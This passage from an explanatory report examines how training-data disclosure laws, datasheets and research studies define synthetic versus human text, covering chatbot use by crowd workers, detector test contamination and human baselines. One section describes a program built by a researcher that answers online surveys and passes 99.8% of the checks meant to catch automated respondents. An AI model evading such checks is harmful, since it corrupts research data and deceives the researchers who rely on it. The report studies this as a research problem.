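Yandex's middle category is the only one here that separates a person's content in a model's words from content that a model made up. The difference matters in the Portuguese experiment, where three-quarters of the 40 billion tokens are synthetic but all of them derive from 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

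These labels depend on who ran the model. A shop's web page is semi-synthetic if Yandex rewrites it, but the same words enter the corpus as natural web text if the shop's owner has a chatbot rewrite the page before publishing it. Every developer in the table therefore counts the polished essay as natural unless a detector removes it.

Labels can also get lost when one project borrows data from another. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists synthetic data separately in the 8.2 trillion tokens used to train a Korean model. But most of the model's newer English web text comes from NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, a project that has rephrased about two trillion tokens. NVIDIA makes such borrowing easier to trace by releasing synthetic collections under their own names, as *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) does for science and code.

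### How two laws define synthetic data

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the compulsory form. Its section on synthetic data covers data that the company, or someone working for it, creates to train a model directly on another AI model's output. Companies must name the models they used. The section excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich data, for example by writing descriptions of images.

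Rewritten pages are a borderline case for that exclusion. Using a model to delete menus and advertisements is cleaning, while a textbook that a model writes from keywords is synthetic. A page that a model rewrites in the style of an encyclopedia is probably synthetic too, because the company trains on the model's sentences, but the company could call the rewriting enrichment.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, also requires developers to describe their training data. Its text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), defines synthetic data generation as a process that starts from seed data and produces "artificial data that have some of the statistical characteristics of the seed data". Rewriting a web page fits this definition well because the page is the seed. A textbook written from a bare list of topics fits less well because the seed is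 not obvious. A program that shuffles the rows of a table and adds random noise would also qualify, even though it uses no AI model.

| | EU template | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Another AI model's output, made for training | Artificial data derived from seed data |
| What developers must disclose | Names or descriptions of the models used | Whether they used it, with the purpose optional |
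| Share of the training data | Not required | Not required |
| AI text on scraped pages | No field | No item |
| Older models | Summaries due by August 2027 | Covers systems released since January 2022 |

Neither law requires developers to report AI text that a crawler picked up by accident, though estimates for the web suggest there is now a lot of it. On the EU form, developers report all four text cases that people might publish, from the spellchecked essay to the article drafted from notes, as scraped data. They give the total size of the text only in three broad bands, the highest being anything over 10 trillion tokens. A company with 20 trillion tokens of human text would therefore tick the same box as one whose 20 trillion tokens were nearly half synthetic.

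Companies have mostly answered in general terms. Apple (2026) lists synthetic data among its sources, after licensed data and data from user studies. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic's first California filings described their data broadly and revealed little about particular datasets. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Ireland found similarly vague answers about synthetic data in the EU summaries. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) adds that most companies name Common Crawl but not which snapshots they used. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the text predates ChatGPT, the one fact that would let them roughly estimate how much AI text it contains.

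By December 2026 the lab had found 80 summaries and believed that 46 models still lacked one. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and gives the two summaries from the developer Pleias an A or better on both. The EU's AI Office has been able to impose fines since August and is investigating.

### Datasheets

Dataset creators can also fill in a datasheet, a voluntary questionnaire about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and permitted uses, in which they can explain how a model generated the data. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) includes one for 3,137 invented notes about 87 invented clients of social services. According to the datasheet, a model wrote each note in late 2025 from structured facts, which the researchers supply with the note. The researchers also checked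 for copying and found that only 13 of about 210,000 distinct ten-word sequences in the notes appeared in the real case files, all of them stock phrases.

The researchers could answer all this because they ran the model themselves. Someone filling in the same questionnaire for a web crawl can give each snapshot's date and the filters applied to it, but only the person who published a page knows how it was written.

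## What counts as human in tests and studies?

Researchers can question the people in a study or watch them work, but they can't do this for text taken from web pages. Evaluations of AI rely on people in four ways. Developers test AI-text detectors on human writing to measure how often the detectors wrongly flag it. They score a model's summaries or labels against reference answers from people. To claim that a model outperforms people, they need a human baseline, meaning people's score on the same test. They also use people's ratings of models' answers to compare and train models.

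If some of the people who write, rate or take tests for a study use AI, the errors go in different directions. If a test set labels an AI-polished essay as human, a detector's correct flag counts as a false alarm. Reference answers that a chatbot helped to write favour models that write like the chatbot. Raters who consult a chatbot pass on its preferences as their own. A human baseline becomes a mix of aided and unaided scores. Suppose people score 60% on a test unaided and 90% with a chatbot. If a third of them secretly use one, the baseline is 70%, and a model that scores 65% seems worse than unaided people when it is better.

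### Crowd workers and chatbots

Many reference answers and ratings come from crowd workers, whom researchers hire for small online tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific. In mid-2023, Veselovsky and colleagues asked MTurk workers to summarise the abstracts of medical papers, then used a classifier and keystroke logs to estimate how many had used a language model (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), they gave a similar task to 168 workers on Prolific, with no instructions about AI.

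Two newer studies tracked how people entered their answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 Americans a short survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, who pasted at least once per open question, or who admitted using AI. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* covers 928 people on Prolific and flags those who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answers.

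| Study | Platform and date | Estimated share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* | MTurk, mid-2023 | 33–46% |
| *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* | Prolific, July 2023 | 33–35% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific, May–July 2025 | About 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | 8% |
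| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, July–August 2025 | 84% |

The lower figures on Prolific in 2025 do not show that AI use fell, because the studies differed. Summarising an abstract is a task well suited to a chatbot, whereas the drone survey asked for opinions and the keystroke study had tried to deter cheating. The MTurk figure may also reflect coordinated activity as well as ordinary people using chatbots, since 41% of the participants there had closely related internet addresses.

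Xu and Malkin count an answer as AI-assisted whether a model wrote it or only corrected its grammar, because they cannot tell these cases apart. They believe editing help would not affect a study's results, but the experiment on opinion pieces described earlier gives some reason to doubt that. In that experiment, readers saw the writers as more extreme after a model had rewritten their paragraphs.

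AI answers can change what a survey finds. When asked how drone operators should handle their data, 11% of the suspected AI users wanted it deleted, compared with 30% of the other participants. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, and six of those named Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants named a scientist.

A small share of such answers also weakens experiments. If 9% of participants give answers that do not depend on what the experiment varies, the measured effect falls to 91% of its true size. The sample a study needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so the study needs about 1.2 times as many people (1/0.91²). Simulations in the keystroke study gave similar results, with effects up to 10% smaller and samples up to 30% larger.

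### Surveys that no person answers

A person who pastes a chatbot's answer into a survey has at least seen the question, but a program can answer a whole survey without anyone reading it. Westwood (2025) built such a program for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. It passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch careless or automated respondents, including logic puzzles. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person.

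Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that a program can complete one survey from a link much more easily than it can remain undetected on a survey platform, where it would need an account with a credible history. They disclose an interest in the matter, as one of them works for Prolific and another has advised it.

Two preprints estimate how common such programs are in online surveys. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It found that 11–16% of respondents on MTurk were automated, compared with 1% or less on each of the other platforms. The automated respondents on MTurk behaved more like scripted bots than chatbots. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests, depending on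 the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of that gap may be due to human inattention, since someone distracted at home can fail a test they would pass in a laboratory.

Prolific funded the first of these studies and built its detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool identified all 125 surveys that chatbots had completed and misclassified none of the 124 that people had completed. Westwood replied that outsiders cannot verify this because Prolific has not released the tool. Rothschild and colleagues make the same complaint about Westwood's code. Without the tool and the code, both the low estimates and the alarming ones are hard to check.

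### Human examples that contain AI text

Sometimes the "human" examples in a detector test are AI text included by mistake. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that in one ready-made test set from DetectRL, a benchmark for text detectors, 336 of the 1,008 texts labelled human contained machine text. On that set, a perfect detector would seem to raise a false alarm on a third of the texts labelled human.

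Unrecorded AI use is harder to fix because no correct copy exists. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, 2026) ran the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero on the original abstracts of published papers. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of the 336 from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. A developer who labeled the recent abstracts as human would conclude that Pangram's specificity had dropped from 100% to 85%.

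Karr and colleagues avoid calling these flags false alarms because some authors may have used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology abstracts and 2% of the recent chemistry abstracts. The usual style of theology papers cannot fully explain the difference, because Pangram flagged none of the theology abstracts from a decade earlier. The flags alone cannot show whether theologians now use AI more than chemists do or whether theologians' own writing has become more like a chatbot's.

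### Labels and ratings that move towards the model

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens when people review a model's suggestions instead of labeling from scratch. They hired 410 annotators to label quotations from community conversations about health and local problems. In the main experiment, five people marked which of 20 themes appeared in each of 200 quotations, and a theme counted if three of them chose it. Some annotators worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's suggestions first.

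In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, labels from a group of annotators working without suggestions matched only 40% of those GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, they matched 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. The suggestions made annotators feel more confident but did not make them faster. When the researchers treated the unaided labels as correct, GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47. When they used labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions, the same GPT-4 answers scored 0.79, partly because those labels reflected the suggestions.

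The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about the community from the data. Unaided annotators found four quotations in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while annotators who saw suggestions found 19. The task was subjective and the annotators were not specialists, so the effect could be smaller for experts or for questions with a clear answer.

Ratings are vulnerable in the same way. To train a chatbot, developers often show people two answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose people choose the shorter of two answers 60% of the time and a chatbot chooses it 30% of the time. If a third of the raters submit the chatbot's choice instead of their own, the shorter answer wins 50% of the time, and the preference for shorter answers disappears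 from the data.

Instructions for raters do not always forbid AI. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the data behind a family of reward models, the guideline for human annotators included sentences about using language models. The developers deleted these sentences when they gave the same guideline to models. Other papers often leave out their rules for raters. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues reviewed 284 papers by hand to see how researchers had people judge long generated texts, and found that the papers frequently omitted details needed to repeat the work.

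### Baselines and their rules

Human baselines have the same gap. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports that introduced tests of how well models answer questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline and only one gave a time limit for human participants. The team then tested people and 20 models on the same 960 questions. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question scored 66.9%, and 13 models beat them. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked scored 81.0%, and only 6 models beat them. Since changing the viewing time and question order more than halved the number of models that beat people, letting participants use a chatbot could matter at least as much.

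Some recent human baselines have precise rules. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of short problems that people should find easy, four people attempted each problem with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The rules banned language models, web search, calculators, code, copying and pasting, and writing assistants. On the 136 problems in the final test, the average person was right 90.8% of the time. The researchers had dropped every problem that fewer than three of the four people solved, which raised this average.

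A baseline can also allow some AI on purpose. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with 24 experts at designing machine-learning experiments. The experts and the models sent their designs to the same AI program, which wrote and ran the code. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This baseline suits the question because it keeps differences in coding ability out of the comparison, though neither "human" nor "AI-assisted" fully describes it.

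### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that a study condition without AI can become hard to run. In early 2025, it asked experienced open-source programmers to list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI.

METR repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, AI now cut the time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

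METR regards these figures as unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier.

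A study can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours unaided. AI cuts six of them to nine hours each and four to two hours each, saving 38 of 100 hours, or 38%. If the developer submits only the first six, the study measures a saving of 6 hours in 60, or 10%.

For that reason, METR thinks its new estimate is probably a lower bound. It is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers cannot choose. It could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, but it expects even more people would decline to take part.

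### Old text, supervision, bans and questions

Text from before 2022 is the most dependable source of human examples for testing detectors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checks two detectors on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT's release, and finds that counting uncertain and "mixed" verdicts raises GPTZero's false alarms about tenfold. However, people have begun to use more words typical of chatbots, according to research that Xu and Malkin cite, so a detector could do well on essays from 2019 and still wrongly flag people who write unaided today. Image-detection tests have a similar problem, because many of their real photographs are a decade old. Old text also can't provide a human baseline for a new test, which needs living participants.

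Supervision gives better evidence about how people work now. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran 39 four-hour laboratory sessions on supplied laptops, with chatbots blocked on the devices and the network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the group without chatbots reported occasional AI use. Recording people's work is cheaper. For the biology test in *ABC-Bench* (2026), the researchers told experts not to use AI, then checked screenshots of their work and compared their submissions with models' answers. Both methods cost money and reduce participants' privacy, which limits the number and kind of people who agree to take part. A typing log also cannot show whether someone got the ideas from a phone.

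A ban on AI is easy to impose, but some participants ignore it. Follow-up work by Veselovsky and colleagues found that up to 24% of crowd workers used a language model after researchers had asked them not to, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025). Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to avoid AI and flagged none of them for using it, compared with 8% of a group they had not asked. The difference is four people, which could be chance. With copy and paste disabled on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

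Asking for answers without AI may work better on AI agents than on people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave their survey to commercial AI agents that can operate a web browser. Claude refused all 30 times when asked to answer without AI, and Gemini refused every version of the survey. Perplexity's agent completed the survey in 7 of 30 attempts, but each time it declined to promise not to use AI.

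Asking people afterwards whether they used AI is easy, but a "no" means little. None of the 150 people on Prolific admitted using it, not even those Xu and Malkin had flagged. Paying for accurate answers may help. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) offered participants $1 for correctly predicting whether a detector would classify any of their texts as AI-generated, and more people said it might than had admitted using a chatbot.

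An unaided baseline may also be the wrong comparison, even if researchers can enforce it. If most programmers or translators now work with AI, a score for people without it describes a way of working that is disappearing. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) criticises the field's focus on whether AI alone can outperform people. But only an unaided score measures what people can do themselves, which matters to teachers and to anyone planning for when the tools fail. Researchers with enough resources should measure people both with and without AI.

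### Stating the human condition

A study can report what it allowed participants to do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, recommends reporting the number of people in a baseline, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, how long they had and what resources they could use. Reporting these details does not prevent cheating, but it lets readers decide whether the study's definition of "human" suits their purpose.

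"No AI" is too vague for this purpose. For example, *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean test of web research, allowed its human participants any conventional search engine but no chatbots. Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the results, so a rule like this needs to cover those too. A study of essay writing could describe its human condition like this:

We recruited 60 adults on Prolific in March 2026. Each had up to 45 minutes to write a 400-word essay in English. Our editor corrected spelling but offered no autocomplete. We allowed web search, but not AI summaries, chatbots, grammar tools or translation programs. We logged typing and pasting but did not record screens. Five people pasted in text or admitted using AI. The average score was 74 with those five essays and 73 without them.

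This shows that someone might have copied from a phone and that the five doubtful essays raised the average by one point. The table compares the example with a pen-and-paper rule and with a rule that allows AI editing but bans AI drafting.

| Test case | Pen and paper only | The example above | AI editing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spellchecked essay | Excluded | Human | Human |
| Autocomplete email | Excluded | Excluded | Unclear |
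| Polished essay | Excluded | Excluded | Human, if the chatbot adds no points |
| Translated essay | Excluded | Excluded | Unclear unless the rule mentions translation |
| Article from notes | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
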